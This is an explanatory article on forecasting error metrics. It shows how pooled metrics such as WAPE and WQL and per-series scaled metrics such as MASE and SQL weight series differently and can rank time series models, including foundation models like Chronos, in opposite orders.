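# Scale-dependent and scale-invariant error metrics in forecasting

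## Forecasts, errors and averages over many series

A forecasting error metric is a formula that compares forecasts with what happened and returns a single number, where lower is usually better. Researchers mostly apply such metrics to many series of different sizes at once, for example the sales of thousands of products or the electricity use of several hundred households. Multiplying any one series and its forecasts by a positive constant leaves a scale-invariant metric unchanged but changes a scale-dependent one, because a series with larger numbers adds larger errors to the total. The two kinds of metric can rank the same pair of models in opposite orders. This matters more than it used to, since a single model may now forecast retail sales, grid load, exchange rates and rainfall.

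### Point forecasts and quantile forecasts

A time series is a sequence of measurements of one quantity at regular intervals, such as a shop's daily sales. The forecaster knows the values up to some date (the history, or context) and wants the next H values, where H is the forecast horizon. A sensible horizon depends on how the forecast will be used. For example, *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks, uses 168 steps (one week) for hourly energy demand and 30 steps for daily retail sales.

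A point forecast gives one number for each future step, such as 100 loaves for the bakery's sales on Friday, but doesn't indicate how far off that number might be. A quantile forecast adds a probability level. The forecast at level 0.9 is the value that the outcome should stay at or below with probability 0.9, so a baker who hates running out might bake that many loaves and accept some waste on most days. The forecast at level 0.5 is the median, which often doubles as the point forecast. The range between the forecasts at levels 0.1 and 0.9 should contain the outcome 80% of the time. Shchur and colleagues use nine levels, from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, which gives a rough outline of the distribution of possible outcomes.

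### Absolute error and quantile loss

The simplest error measure for a point forecast is the absolute error, the distance between the forecast and the outcome. If a bakery sells 100 loaves, forecasts of 90 and 110 both have an absolute error of 10. The average absolute error over many forecasts is called the mean absolute error (MAE).

The main alternative is to square each error before averaging, which gives large misses much more weight. Kolassa, Rostami-Tabar and Siemsen illustrate the difference in *Error measures*, a chapter of their textbook on demand forecasting, with an example in which demand alternates between 10 and 12 for ten months while the forecast stays at 11. Every forecast is off by 1, so the mean absolute error and the mean squared error both equal 1. If demand in one month is 20 instead of 10, the mean absolute error rises to 1.8 and the mean squared error to 9.

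Absolute error will not do for a forecast at level 0.9, because that forecast is supposed to lie above the outcome most of the time. Quantile loss, also known as pinball loss, handles this by weighting the two directions differently. Write q for the level, f for the forecast and y for the outcome:

- if the outcome is above the forecast, the loss is q × (y − f);
- otherwise, the loss is (1 − q) × (f − y).

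With an outcome of 100, the same two forecasts cost very different amounts depending on the level.

| Level | Forecast of 90 | Forecast of 110 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 1 |

At level 0.9, a forecast that is 10 too low incurs a loss of 9, and one that is 10 too high incurs a loss of 1. These weights make the 0.9 quantile the best forecast on average. Raising a forecast by one small unit reduces the loss by 0.9 of a unit when the outcome lies above the forecast and increases it by 0.1 when the outcome lies below. If the outcome lies below with probability P, the expected reduction is 0.9 × (1 − P) and the expected increase is 0.1 × P. The two are equal when P is 0.9, so the expected loss falls when a forecast below the 0.9 quantile is raised or one above it is lowered. Griffiths (2020), in slides on forecast verification, gives the version for the 75th percentile,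 with weights of 0.75 and 0.25.

At level 0.5 the two weights are equal and the loss is half the absolute error. Some authors, including Shchur and colleagues, double the formula to remove the half. With doubling, the bakery's losses at level 0.9 would be 18 and 2. *Chronos* (Ansari, Stella and colleagues, 2024), which introduced Amazon's forecasting model of that name, leaves the loss as above and multiplies by 2 at a later step. The doubling doesn't change how models compare, but it can confuse readers who compare numbers from different papers.

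### The seasonal naive forecast

An error of 10 loaves means little without something to compare it with, usually the error of a forecast that takes no skill to produce. One such forecast is the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from one season earlier. For example, it uses last January's value for next January in monthly data, or last Wednesday's value for next Wednesday in daily data.

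Suppose a shop sold 40 electric fans in January, 60 in April and 200 in July. The seasonal naive method forecasts the same sales for those months of the next year. If the shop then sells 46, 57 and 215, the absolute errors are 6, 3 and 15, with a mean of 8. A model with a mean absolute error of 8 or more for those months is no more accurate by this measure than repeating last year's sales.

This kind of baseline can be hard to beat. *Low-hanging fruit*, another chapter of the same textbook, cites Morlidge's finding that half of the forecasts across several businesses did no better than the plain naive forecast, which repeats the latest observation. On 15 datasets, most of them from strongly seasonal fields such as energy and transport, Ansari and colleagues found the seasonal naive forecast competitive with statistical methods that fit each series separately. They also used it as the baseline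 for comparing models, dividing each model's score on a dataset by the seasonal naive forecast's score there.

The rule can also be applied to past data alone. Averaging its absolute errors over a series' history gives the series' typical change from one season to the next, called the seasonal error. This is larger for series with bigger numbers and bigger swings, which makes it a natural unit for measuring each series' forecast errors.

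### From one series to many

The choice of unit hardly matters for a single series, because dividing every model's error by the same constant doesn't change the models' ranking. But when errors are averaged over two or more series, the unit used for each series affects its weight in the average, which can change the ranking.

Suppose one shop sells about 5 units a day and another about 5,000. A model misses by 2 units at the small shop and by 250 at the large one. The mean absolute error is 126, and the small shop accounts for less than 1% of it. A perfect forecast for the small shop would lower the average only to 125, while trimming the large shop's error by 1%, from 250 to 247.5, would lower it to 124.75. Choosing between models by this average therefore mostly means choosing the one that forecasts the large shop best.

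Dividing each error by that shop's usual sales gives 0.4 and 0.05, so the small shop now supplies almost nine tenths of the total. Both averages are calculated correctly, but they weight the shops differently, and nothing in the forecasts determines which weights are right. *Error measures* points out that the slower-selling product may matter as much as the faster one, or more. However, 250 unsold units take up more shelf space than 2, which is a reason to average the errors in units.

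Forecasters were slow to take scale dependence seriously. Armstrong and Collopy (1992), in *Error Measures For Generalizing About Forecasting Methods*, recall a 1982 survey of 145 experts on how to compare methods across series. Root mean squared error was the most popular measure among practitioners, and even more so among academics. It is about the worst choice for series of unequal size. If one series is a thousand times larger than another and the percentage errors are the same, squaring gives the larger one a million times the weight.

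The M-competition, a large contest between forecasting methods, covered 1,001 series. In 1986 Zellner was misled by its results when he declared a Bayesian method the most accurate because its root mean squared error was lowest. Two years later Chatfield reanalyzed the data and showed that just five of the series dominated the ranking.

Armstrong and Collopy then checked how stable such rankings are. They split a sample of M-competition series into small groups, ranked the same methods within each group, and correlated the rankings. The average correlation was 0.20 for the root mean squared error, 0.50 for the mean absolute percentage error (which divides each error by the outcome), and between 0.53 and 0.70 for three measures that compare a method with the naive forecast on each series. Squaring makes any measure more variable, which probably explains part of the gap, so the comparison does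 not isolate the effect of scale. Still, a ranking that depends mostly on which large series are in the sample is a poor guide to the ranking in another sample.

Dividing by the outcome fails when the outcome is zero. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, showed that percentage and relative measures can be infinite or undefined on ordinary data, such as the monthly sales of a lubricant. They proposed the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which divides by the average error of a naive forecast over the series' own history. The denominator is now usually the error of a seasonal naive forecast. The other main metric here, the weighted quantile loss (WQL), instead adds up the quantile losses of all series before dividing once by the total size of the outcomes.

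### What a model minimises and how people judge it

Modern forecasting models learn from data, and researchers use a formula for error at two stages. The training procedure adjusts the model's parameters step by step to reduce the error, called the training loss. Researchers then use an evaluation metric to report how well the finished model performs on data they kept out of training.

The formulas used to train and evaluate a model can be the same, but often they are not, and a model can then do well on one at the expense of the other. Suppose a spare part sells 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10 units over five weeks, and a model must give one constant forecast. Training on squared error leads to the mean, which is 2. That forecast has a mean absolute error of 3.2, while a forecast of zero every week has a mean absolute error of 2. The training correctly found the mean, but the median, which is zero here,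 minimises absolute error.

Chronos was trained with a different loss from the metrics used to evaluate it. Ansari and colleagues trained it with cross-entropy, the standard loss for language models, which is low when the model gives high probability to the correct next item. They evaluated it with MASE and WQL. How closely each metric follows the training loss is unknown until someone checks.

### Time series foundation models

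Classical forecasting methods fit a separate model to each series. Later neural networks learned from all the series in a dataset together, and the most recent ones learn from many datasets. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (Chen and Wang, 2026) describes a time series foundation model as one that learns from a large and varied collection of series and then forecasts a new one from its history alone, without re-estimating any parameters. This is usually called zero-shot forecasting, and it resembles the way a language model continues a text that was not in its training data.

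*A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) gives TimeGPT as an early example of a time series foundation model. *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) covers six more recent ones: Chronos-2, TiRex, Moirai-2.0, Sundial, TimesFM and Toto. Such models are small by the standards of language models, with tens to hundreds of millions of parameters according to Laglil, Pracca and colleagues (2026) in *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning*. Their training collections are large, though. For the original Chronos, Ansari and colleagues drew on 28 datasets with about 890,000 series and 84 billion observations.

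The typical values of series in such a collection can differ by many orders of magnitude, as Stepka, Potosnak and colleagues (2026) note in *Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models*. Neural networks train badly on such inputs, so most of these models first divide each series by some measure of its size. Chronos uses the mean absolute value of the history. If the small shop sold 4, 5 and 6 units on the last three days, the mean is 5 and the network receives 0.8, 1 and 1.2. If the large shop sold 4,000, 5,000 and 6,000, the network receives the same numbers. If it forecasts 1.1 for the next day, multiplying by each shop's mean gives 5.5 units for the small shop and 5,500 for the large one. Other models also subtract an offset, such as the mean, before dividing. Ansari and colleagues preferred plain division because it leaves zeros as zeros, and a zero often has a specific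 meaning, such as a day without sales or no solar output at night.

Chronos also needs the division because it sorts the scaled values into a fixed set of bins. It treats each bin as a word in a vocabulary, so it can use a language model's architecture and loss for forecasting. More bins allow finer distinctions between values.

Ansari and colleagues increased the number of bins, which should have made the model more precise. MASE improved modestly with more bins, while WQL improved at first and then got worse.

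## What it means for a metric to be scale-invariant

MASE and WQL both divide forecast errors by a measure of size, and researchers have described both as scale-independent. But they divide at different points in the calculation, so a change to the data can alter one score without altering the other.

### The formulas

Suppose there are N series, each with forecasts for the same number of future steps. Four quantities for each series i are enough for nearly all the formulas:

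- Eᵢ is the mean absolute error of its point forecasts.
- Qᵢ is its mean quantile loss over all forecast steps and quantile levels, without doubling.
- Yᵢ is the mean absolute value of its outcomes.
- aᵢ is its seasonal error, the mean of |y(t) − y(t − m)| over the history, where m is the number of steps in a season.

In the table, Σ means a sum over all N series.

| Metric | Full name | Formula |
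|---|---|---|
| MAE | mean absolute error | (1/N) × Σ Eᵢ |
| MAPE | mean absolute percentage error | mean of (absolute error ÷ absolute outcome) over all steps and series |
| WAPE | weighted absolute percentage error | Σ Eᵢ ÷ Σ Yᵢ |
| WQL | weighted quantile loss | 2 × Σ Qᵢ ÷ Σ Yᵢ |
| MASE | mean absolute scaled error | (1/N) × Σ (Eᵢ ÷ aᵢ) |
| SQL | scaled quantile loss | (1/N) × Σ (2 × Qᵢ ÷ aᵢ) |

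WAPE and WQL are pooled metrics, which divide one sum by another. MASE and SQL are per-series scaled metrics, which use a separate divisor for each series. MAPE divides the error at each time step, before averaging.

The choice of m affects MASE and SQL. For the M4 competition data, Stepka and colleagues set it to 24 for hourly series, 12 for monthly series and 1 for daily series. With m = 1, the seasonal error is the average change from one step to the next. Two MASE figures for the same data are comparable only if both use the same m.

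If 0.5 is the only quantile level and the point forecast is the median, the doubled loss 2 × Qᵢ equals the absolute error Eᵢ, so WQL equals WAPE and SQL equals MASE. The developers of AutoGluon, an open-source forecasting library, note both equivalences in its source code. If a model instead gives its mean as the point forecast, its MASE can differ from its SQL at level 0.5.

This matters when a results table mixes models with and without quantile forecasts. For models without them, Stepka and colleagues treat the point forecast as the median and compute WQL at level 0.5 alone, so the reported WQL is a WAPE. This value tends to be higher because the loss is usually largest at the median. For normally distributed outcomes and perfect quantile forecasts, the average loss over the nine levels from 0.1 to 0.9 is about 77% of the loss at the median. The table still allows a fair comparison between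 two versions of one model, but not between a point forecaster and a quantile forecaster.

Published formulas also differ in whether they average or sum over the quantile levels. AutoGluon's code averages, but the formula printed above the code shows a sum. Shchur and colleagues likewise print SQL as a sum over nine levels, which is nine times the average. A reader who implements a formula as printed may therefore get numbers several times larger than the published ones.

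### Three tests

Each of the following tests changes the data and the forecasts together and then recomputes the metric.

The first test multiplies every series by the same constant, as when a company converts all its sales figures from euros to cents. The MAE becomes 100 times larger. The other five metrics stay the same, because the error and its divisor grow by the same factor.

The second test multiplies each series by its own constant. The two shops from the earlier example have sales of 5 and 5,000 and forecast errors of 2 and 250. Suppose their seasonal errors are 2 and 500. The WAPE is 252 ÷ 5,005, or about 5%, and the MASE is the average of 1 and 0.5, which is 0.75. Now suppose the small shop sells flour and switches from recording its sales in kilograms to grams. Its sales become 5,000, its forecast error 2,000 and its seasonal error 2,000. The forecasts are exactly as good as before,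 and the MASE is still 0.75, but the WAPE rises to 2,250 ÷ 10,000, or 22.5%.

Real datasets contain such arbitrary units. One dataset Ansari and colleagues used to test Chronos contains daily rainfall, minimum and maximum temperature, and solar radiation from Australian weather stations. Computing WQL on it requires adding errors in rainfall to errors in temperature. If the rainfall is in millimetres, switching to inches would divide its contribution to the total loss by 25.4 without changing the temperature errors.

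The third test adds a constant to a series and to its forecasts. Temperature is the standard example, because zero on the Celsius scale is a convention. Suppose a city's temperature stays above freezing and averages 10 °C over the forecast period, the forecasts miss by 2 degrees on average, and the seasonal error is 2.5 degrees. Converting to kelvin adds 273.15 to every value, while converting to Fahrenheit multiplies every value by 1.8 and then adds 32.

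| Unit | Mean outcome | Mean error | Seasonal error | WAPE | MASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celsius | 10 | 2 | 2.5 | 20% | 0.8 |
| Fahrenheit | 50 | 3.6 | 4.5 | 7.2% | 0.8 |
| Kelvin | 283.15 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.7% | 0.8 |

The same temperature forecasts can have a WAPE of 20% in Celsius, which sounds mediocre, and 0.7% in Kelvin, which sounds excellent. Converting to Kelvin adds a constant to every temperature, which increases WAPE's divisor but leaves the forecast errors unchanged. MASE is the same in both units because its divisor is an average of differences between temperatures, and the constant cancels out of each difference. WQL has the same divisor as WAPE and therefore the same weakness.

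The three tests concern only the metric, so they assume that the forecasts change along with the data. A real model's forecasts may not. Chronos, for example, divides its input by the mean absolute value of the history, so if that mean is 10 °C, readings of 10 and 12 degrees become 1 and 1.2. In kelvin they become 1 and 1.007, so the network receives a much flatter series and may well forecast it differently.

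| Metric | Multiply all series by one constant | Multiply each series by its own constant | Add a constant to a series |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | changes | changes | unchanged |
| MAPE | unchanged | unchanged | changes |
| WAPE | unchanged | changes | changes |
| WQL | unchanged | changes | changes |
| MASE | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| SQL | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |

The second test separates the scale-invariant metrics (MAPE, MASE and SQL) from the scale-dependent ones (MAE, WAPE and WQL).

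A metric's score can change without affecting which model is chosen. All models tested on the same data share the divisor of WAPE, so WAPE ranks them exactly as MAE does. Adding a constant to the data changes only that shared divisor, so the ranking by WAPE or WQL stays the same. But multiplying each series by its own constant can reorder the models, because it changes how much each series contributes to the total error.

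The same reasoning applies to the scores that Ansari and colleagues report relative to the seasonal naive forecast. The total outcome appears in the WQL of both the model and the baseline, so it cancels, leaving the model's total quantile loss divided by the baseline's. This ratio is the same in Celsius and in kelvin, so the relative score passes the third test. It still fails the second, because both totals consist mostly of losses on the series with the largest numbers.

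### Why researchers disagree about WQL

Three groups call WQL scale-dependent. Ansari and colleagues write that its value depends on "the relative scale of all series in the dataset". AutoGluon's developers explain in their code comments that series with large absolute values contribute more to the loss. Shchur and colleagues contrast WQL with SQL on the same grounds.

Two papers from 2026 describe WQL as scale-independent. *EIDOS* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a family of forecasting models of the same name, explains that WQL divides by the total absolute value of the target series "to ensure scale independence". Stepka and colleagues (2026) call MASE and WQL "two scale-independent metrics".

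The groups' statements about WQL differ because their formulas differ, and each statement is correct for its own formula. Both 2026 papers define WQL for a single series and sum only over its forecast steps. With one series, multiplying all series by one constant is the same as multiplying each by its own constant, and WQL does not change. The other three groups define WQL for a whole dataset and sum over series as well as steps. That version does not change when all series are multiplied by one constant, but it can change when each is multiplied by its own.

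The wording still matters because a reader may take "scale-independent" to mean that every series counts equally. That depends on how the researchers combine the series, which a formula for one series doesn't specify. In one experiment, Stepka and colleagues averaged MASE across forecasts but computed WQL as a ratio of sums within each sampling frequency. For the 48,000 monthly series in M4, WQL is therefore a pooled metric and fails the second test. Their main subject is how large series dominate training, so this distinction affects how to read their WQL results.

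Another option is to use the single-series formula to compute a separate WQL for each stretch of data and then summarise the results. *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* (2026) does this for Chronos models on daily rainfall. The median WQL over the test windows is 1.0000, which is the score of a forecast of zero rain at every quantile level. If y millimetres fall and the forecast at level q is zero, the doubled loss is 2 × q × y. Averaged over the nine levels, this equals y, and dividing by y gives 1. With this forecast, a window with 2 millimetres of rain and one with 200 both score 1 and count equally in the summary, whereas a pooled WQL would give the second window 100 times the weight of the first.

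So WQL can refer to two metrics that behave differently under the second test. From here on, WQL means the pooled version defined by Ansari and colleagues.

Zhou and colleagues also mistakenly describe WQL as the main probabilistic metric of *fev-bench*. Shchur and colleagues chose SQL for that role, partly because it is scale-independent, and report WQL only in a supplement.

### Where MASE came from

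By the early 1990s, researchers comparing methods across many series had begun to move from root mean squared error to unit-free measures. Besides percentage errors, Armstrong and Collopy describe "Percent Better", the share of forecasts on which a method is more accurate than the naive forecast. It does not depend on the scale of the data, but it also does not reflect the size of the errors, so a method that is slightly more accurate than the naive forecast nine times and far less accurate once scores 90%.

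Hyndman and Koehler surveyed the field in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, first released as a working paper in 2005, and recommended none of the measures used in the M-competition or the later M3-competition. To show why, they applied four simple forecasting methods, including the naive forecast and the historical mean, to three series: one from the M3-competition, the monthly stock returns of the Walt Disney Corporation, and the monthly sales of a lubricant sold in large containers.

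Percentage errors failed on the last two because both contain zeros. The Disney returns also contain negative values, which can make a variant called the symmetric MAPE negative. It divides the absolute error by the average of the outcome and the forecast. If the outcome is −3 and the forecast is 1, the absolute error is 4 and the average is −1, so the result is −400%, although a measure of absolute error should never be negative.

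The M3 series poses a different problem because some consecutive values are equal. The relative error divides a method's error at each step by the naive forecast's error at that step. When a value repeats, the naive forecast is exactly right, so the divisor is zero and the relative error is undefined. Divisors near zero can also make the relative error very large. Hyndman and Koehler point out that relative errors have an undefined mean and infinite variance, so their average may not converge however many forecasts one collects.

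One could instead average the errors first, then divide a method's mean error over the test period by the naive forecast's mean error over the same period. This works if there are several forecasts for each series. With only one forecast per series, this ratio equals the relative error.

For MASE, Hyndman and Koehler instead divided by the naive forecast's average absolute error over the history. A history usually contains many changes, and this average is zero only if the series never changed. The average is also known before the test period begins, is the same for every model, and works with a single forecast. Of the measures they compared, only MASE gave usable values on all three series, and they proposed it as the standard measure.

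*Percentage and Relative Error Measures in Forecast Evaluation* shows that percentage and relative measures can also reward forecasts that are too low or too high. Suppose a product will sell 50, 100 or 200 units with equal probability. A forecast of 100, the median, has percentage errors of 100%, 0% and 50%, which average 50%. A forecast of 50 has errors of 0%, 50% and 75%, which average about 42%. A forecaster judged by MAPE would therefore do better to forecast 50, but a shop that stocked only 50 units would run out two times in three. The mean absolute error is lower for the median, at 50 units against 67 for the forecast of 50. MASE divides this error by a constant calculated from past data, so it also favours the median.

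In *A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error*, Franses (2015) shows that scaled errors meet the requirements of the usual test of whether two methods are equally accurate, and that several other criteria do not. The test, which Diebold and Mariano introduced in 1995, takes the difference between the methods' losses at each step and checks whether its average is distinguishable from zero. It requires losses with well-behaved averages and variances.

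Davydenko and Fildes (2016), in *Forecast Error Measures*, criticize MASE for its vulnerability to very small divisors and for its use of a plain average over series. For example, if a method has half the benchmark's error on one series and twice its error on another, the ratios are 0.5 and 2. Their plain average is 1.25, which makes the method look 25% worse than the benchmark. Swapping the method and the benchmark also gives 1.25, so each looks worse than the other. The geometric mean of the ratios is 1 in both directions, and Davydenko and Fildes recommend a weighted version of it. Ansari et al. and Shchur et al. use a geometric mean to combine scores from different datasets, but they still average MASE arithmetically within each dataset.

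A forecast can have a MASE above 1 and still beat the naive forecast on the test data. MASE divides by the average error of naive forecasts on past data, often for only one step ahead, whereas the test may require forecasts many steps ahead, so the naive forecast can itself score far more than 1. Stepka and colleagues report a MASE of 1.76 for the seasonal naive forecast on the M3 data and 2.06 on M4. Their best model on M3 scores 1.61, which is well above 1 but clearly better than the baseline. It is safer to compare a model's MASE with the seasonal naive forecast's score on the same test data than with 1.

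### Two choices, four metrics

SQL extends MASE to quantile forecasts. Shchur and colleagues adopted it for this reason, and note that the M4 and M5 competitions used equivalent metrics. They also observe that SQL differs from WQL in the same way that MASE differs from WAPE. SQL and MASE scale the errors of each series separately, whereas WQL and WAPE pool them. SQL and WQL evaluate a range of quantiles, whereas MASE and WAPE evaluate only the median.

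| | Median only | All quantile levels |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | WAPE | WQL |
| Per-series scaled | MASE | SQL |

Moving along a row changes which part of the forecast is scored, and the rainfall experiment shows how much this can matter. Most days in that data are dry, so a forecast median of zero is often the best available. The Chronos model with 46 million parameters had a mean MASE of 0.6398, the same to four decimal places as a forecast of zero every day. The smallest Chronos model had the same MASE as each larger one on at least 97% of the windows. Even if one of them had been much better at judging the chance of a downpour, its MASE could not have reflected this, because that information is in the upper quantiles.

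Moving down a column changes the weight of each series. It also replaces a divisor based on the level of the outcomes with one based on past changes, which is why the metrics in the lower row pass the temperature test. Only the change in weights can affect how models rank on a single dataset, because the pooled divisor is the same for every model.

MASE and WQL, which Ansari and colleagues reported for Chronos, are in opposite corners of the table, so when they disagree, the cause may be the weighting of the series, the quantiles away from the median, or both. Adding either WAPE or SQL would help separate the two causes. If WAPE agrees with WQL rather than MASE, the weighting is enough to produce the disagreement. If WAPE agrees with MASE, the disagreement comes from the quantiles away from the median.

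## How the weighting of series can reverse a comparison

MASE and WAPE score the same point forecasts, so they can rank two models differently only because they weight the series differently. The formulas show what those weights are and when they reverse a comparison.

### Two averages of the same numbers

Let Mᵢ be the MASE of series i on its own, which is Eᵢ ÷ aᵢ. Then Eᵢ = aᵢ × Mᵢ, and the formulas for the whole dataset become:

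- MASE = (1/N) × Σ Mᵢ
- WAPE = Σ (aᵢ × Mᵢ) ÷ Σ Yᵢ

MASE is the plain average of the N per-series values Mᵢ. WAPE multiplies each Mᵢ by that series' seasonal error aᵢ, adds the results, and divides by the total outcome. Since the total outcome is the same for every model, WAPE ranks models by a weighted average of the Mᵢ, with weights proportional to aᵢ. The two shops from the earlier example had seasonal errors of 2 and 500, so the large shop's MASE has 250 times the weight of the small shop's in WAPE.

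The same substitution works for quantile forecasts. If Sᵢ is the SQL of series i, then the overall SQL is the plain average of the Sᵢ, and WQL is Σ (aᵢ × Sᵢ) ÷ Σ Yᵢ. Everything below about MASE and WAPE therefore also holds for SQL and WQL.

A series is "large" here if its typical changes are large, whatever the size of its values. A shop that sells about 5,000 units a day and varies by 2 has the same seasonal error as a shop that sells about 5 and varies by 2, so their MASEs have equal weight in WAPE. But series with large values usually have large changes too.

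The identity assumes that all series have the same forecast horizon, as do the formulas for both metrics in *AutoGluon-TimeSeries* (2023). If horizons differ, series with longer horizons contribute more terms to the pooled sums, and each series' weight becomes its horizon times aᵢ. The M1 competition's monthly series have a horizon of 18 steps and its yearly series 6, so pooling them would triple the weight of a monthly series relative to a yearly one with the same seasonal error. Stepka and colleagues avoid this by calculating WQL separately for each frequency.

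The formula for MASE printed in *AutoGluon-TimeSeries* divides by the sum of past changes instead of their average. Anyone who implemented it literally would give a series with ten times as much history about a tenth of the weight.

### Ten series, one of them large

Suppose nine series have a seasonal error of 1 and a tenth has a seasonal error of 100. A model has a MASE of 1 on all ten. A new version lowers the MASE to 0.90 on the first nine and raises it to 1.05 on the tenth.

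| | MASE on each small series | MASE on the large series | MASE over all ten | Σ (aᵢ × Mᵢ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.000 | 109.0 |
| New version | 0.90 | 1.05 | 0.915 | 113.1 |
| Change | −10% | +5% | −8.5% | +3.8% |

MASE falls by 8.5%, but WAPE rises by 3.8% because the large series adds 5 to the weighted sum, while the nine small series together lower it by only 0.9. If the outcomes of each series average ten times its seasonal error, WAPE rises from 10% to about 10.4%.

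A 0.9% rise in the large series' error would cancel the nine gains in WAPE, while cancelling them in MASE would take a 90% rise. Any rise between those two figures improves MASE and worsens WAPE, so the two metrics conflict over a wide range of values.

### The condition for a conflict

Let dᵢ be the change in Mᵢ from one model to another, so that a negative dᵢ is an improvement. The change in MASE is the mean of the dᵢ. The change in WAPE is proportional to the mean of aᵢ × dᵢ, which splits into two parts:

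mean(a × d) = mean(a) × mean(d) + cov(a, d)

The last term is the covariance, the average over all series of (aᵢ − mean(a)) × (dᵢ − mean(d)). It is positive when series with larger seasonal errors tend to have larger values of d, meaning smaller gains or outright losses. WAPE falls only if the right-hand side is negative.

In the ten-series example, mean(a) is 10.9 and mean(d) is −0.085, so their product is −0.93. Adding the covariance of 1.34 gives 0.41, so WAPE rises even though MASE falls.

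A change that improves MASE worsens WAPE only if the covariance is larger than mean(a) times the improvement. This happens when errors fall on small series and rise on large ones. If errors instead fall on large series and rise on small ones, WAPE improves and MASE can get worse.

MASE and WAPE cannot disagree if all the seasonal errors are equal or the change is the same on every series, because the covariance is then zero. They also cannot disagree if every series improves, since any average with positive weights will then fall. If they do disagree, the new model must be worse on at least one series, so it is worth looking at the errors series by series.

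Dividing the condition by mean(a) shows how strong the link between size and change has to be. WAPE gets worse despite a better MASE if

r × (SD(a) ÷ mean(a)) × SD(d) > −mean(d)

where r is the correlation between a and d, and SD is the standard deviation. Suppose the average gain in MASE is 0.05, the gains vary between series with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the seasonal errors have a standard deviation three times their mean. A correlation of 0.17 is then enough. On a scatter plot of change against size, a correlation that weak would be hard to see.

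### The effective number of series

A weighted average that rests mostly on one series is nearly as noisy as that series alone. The effective number of series measures this:

effective number = (Σ aᵢ)² ÷ Σ aᵢ²

The effective number of series is the square of the sum of the seasonal errors, divided by the sum of their squares. It equals N if all the seasonal errors are the same, and approaches 1 as one series comes to dominate. For the ten series it is 109² ÷ 10,009, or about 1.2. If the changes dᵢ are independent and equally variable, their weighted average is as noisy as a plain average over 1.2 series. So a model that happens to do well on the large series will probably have the better WAPE, however it does on the other nine.

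Adding small series raises the effective number of series only slowly. With 99 small series instead of nine, it is still just 3.9. Hewamalage, Montero-Manso and colleagues (2021) describe the same problem in *A Look at the Evaluation Setup of the M5 Forecasting Competition*. They explain that when series with large values dominate the average error, the comparison is "effectively" on a single series, where chance and the dependence between successive errors easily produce spurious rankings.

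A small share of the series can carry most of the weight even when no single series is extremely large. Suppose the natural logarithms of the seasonal errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2. The seasonal errors of the middle two thirds of the series then span a factor of roughly 50. In a very large dataset of this kind, the effective number of series is about 2% of the actual number.

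MASE weights the Mᵢ equally, but one of them can still be enormous if its series has a seasonal error close to zero. In *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026), one nearly constant Danish hydropower series in a group of 47 raised the average MASE of two neural models to around a million.

### Reversals in real data

In *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, Islam and Mohammed (2026) compare point forecasts with equal horizons, so only the weights differ. They used data from Field Nation, a marketplace where companies hire technicians for on-site work, and forecast the monthly spending of 1,887 customers six months ahead from eight starting dates. Their baseline was a seasonal naive forecast adjusted for recent momentum. LightGBM, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, had an average MASE of 1.002 against 1.216 for the baseline, an improvement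 of 18%. But when Islam and Mohammed pooled the absolute errors of all customers and months, LightGBM was significantly worse than the baseline. It must have done worse mainly for customers whose spending varies by large amounts.

For most of the methods they tested, the comparison did not reverse in this way. They ranked 25 methods by the root mean squared scaled error (RMSSE), a relative of MASE that squares the errors. Of the 22 methods that ranked above the baseline, 19 also beat it significantly on the pooled errors. LightGBM and one other method were significantly worse than the baseline, and the remaining method was indistinguishable from it. Weighting each customer's score by average monthly volume moved the baseline only from 23rd place to 20th. This fits the condition above, because when a method is much better for most customers, large and small, the covariance would have to be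 very large to cancel the gain.

Stepka and colleagues found a larger reversal with quantile forecasts. They trained two copies of a small Chronos-2 model that differed only in whether the training loss used scaled values or original units. On the 617 monthly series of the M1 competition, with a horizon of 18 months, the copy trained on scaled values had a 5.6% lower MASE (1.238 against 1.312) but a 23.5% higher WQL (0.162 against 0.131). These are averages over four training runs. The standard deviations of the WQL between runs were 0.016 and 0.007, so luck in training is unlikely to explain the gap.

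The size of the gain in MASE did not predict the change in WQL. On the 1,428 monthly series of the M3 competition, with the same horizon, the same copy of Chronos-2 again had a 5.6% lower MASE, and this time its WQL was also lower, by 0.5%. A reversal can also occur with a large number of series. On the 48,000 monthly series of M4, training a different model, Moirai-2.0, on scaled values lowered its MASE by 2.5% but raised its WQL by 5.0%.

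The weighting of series, the quantiles away from the median, or both could have caused these reversals. PatchTST, a third model in the same experiment, isolates the effect of the weighting because it produces only point forecasts, so its reported WQL is a WAPE.

| Monthly series | Change in PatchTST's MASE | Change in PatchTST's WAPE |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | −51.9% | −15.7% |
| M3 | −54.2% | −36.4% |
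| M4 | −58.2% | −37.4% |

The same copy of PatchTST scores better on both metrics, but the improvement is much larger in MASE on all three datasets. Both metrics are computed from the same point forecasts, so the difference comes from the weights, and the error must have fallen proportionally more on series with small seasonal errors. If Chronos-2 followed the same pattern but also lost some accuracy on the large series, that would produce the reversal on M1.

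Hewamalage and colleagues measured how much the choice of metric affects a whole leaderboard. They ranked the 50 best entries in the M5 competition by several metrics. The competition asked for forecasts of Walmart's daily sales at 12 levels of aggregation, from single products in single stores up to the company-wide total. Rankings by MASE had a correlation of 0.68 with rankings by MAE, which orders models exactly as the pooled WAPE does. Rankings by MASE and RMSSE had a correlation of 0.94, so squaring the errors changed the order much less than removing the scaling did. The 0.68 is a rough figure, partly because rankings by MAE were unstable between halves of the data. The study's version of MASE also gives each level of aggregation equal weight, unlike a plain average over all series.

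### One series in one forecast window

With only one series and one forecast window, there is nothing to weight. The identity reduces to

WAPE = (a ÷ Y) × MASE

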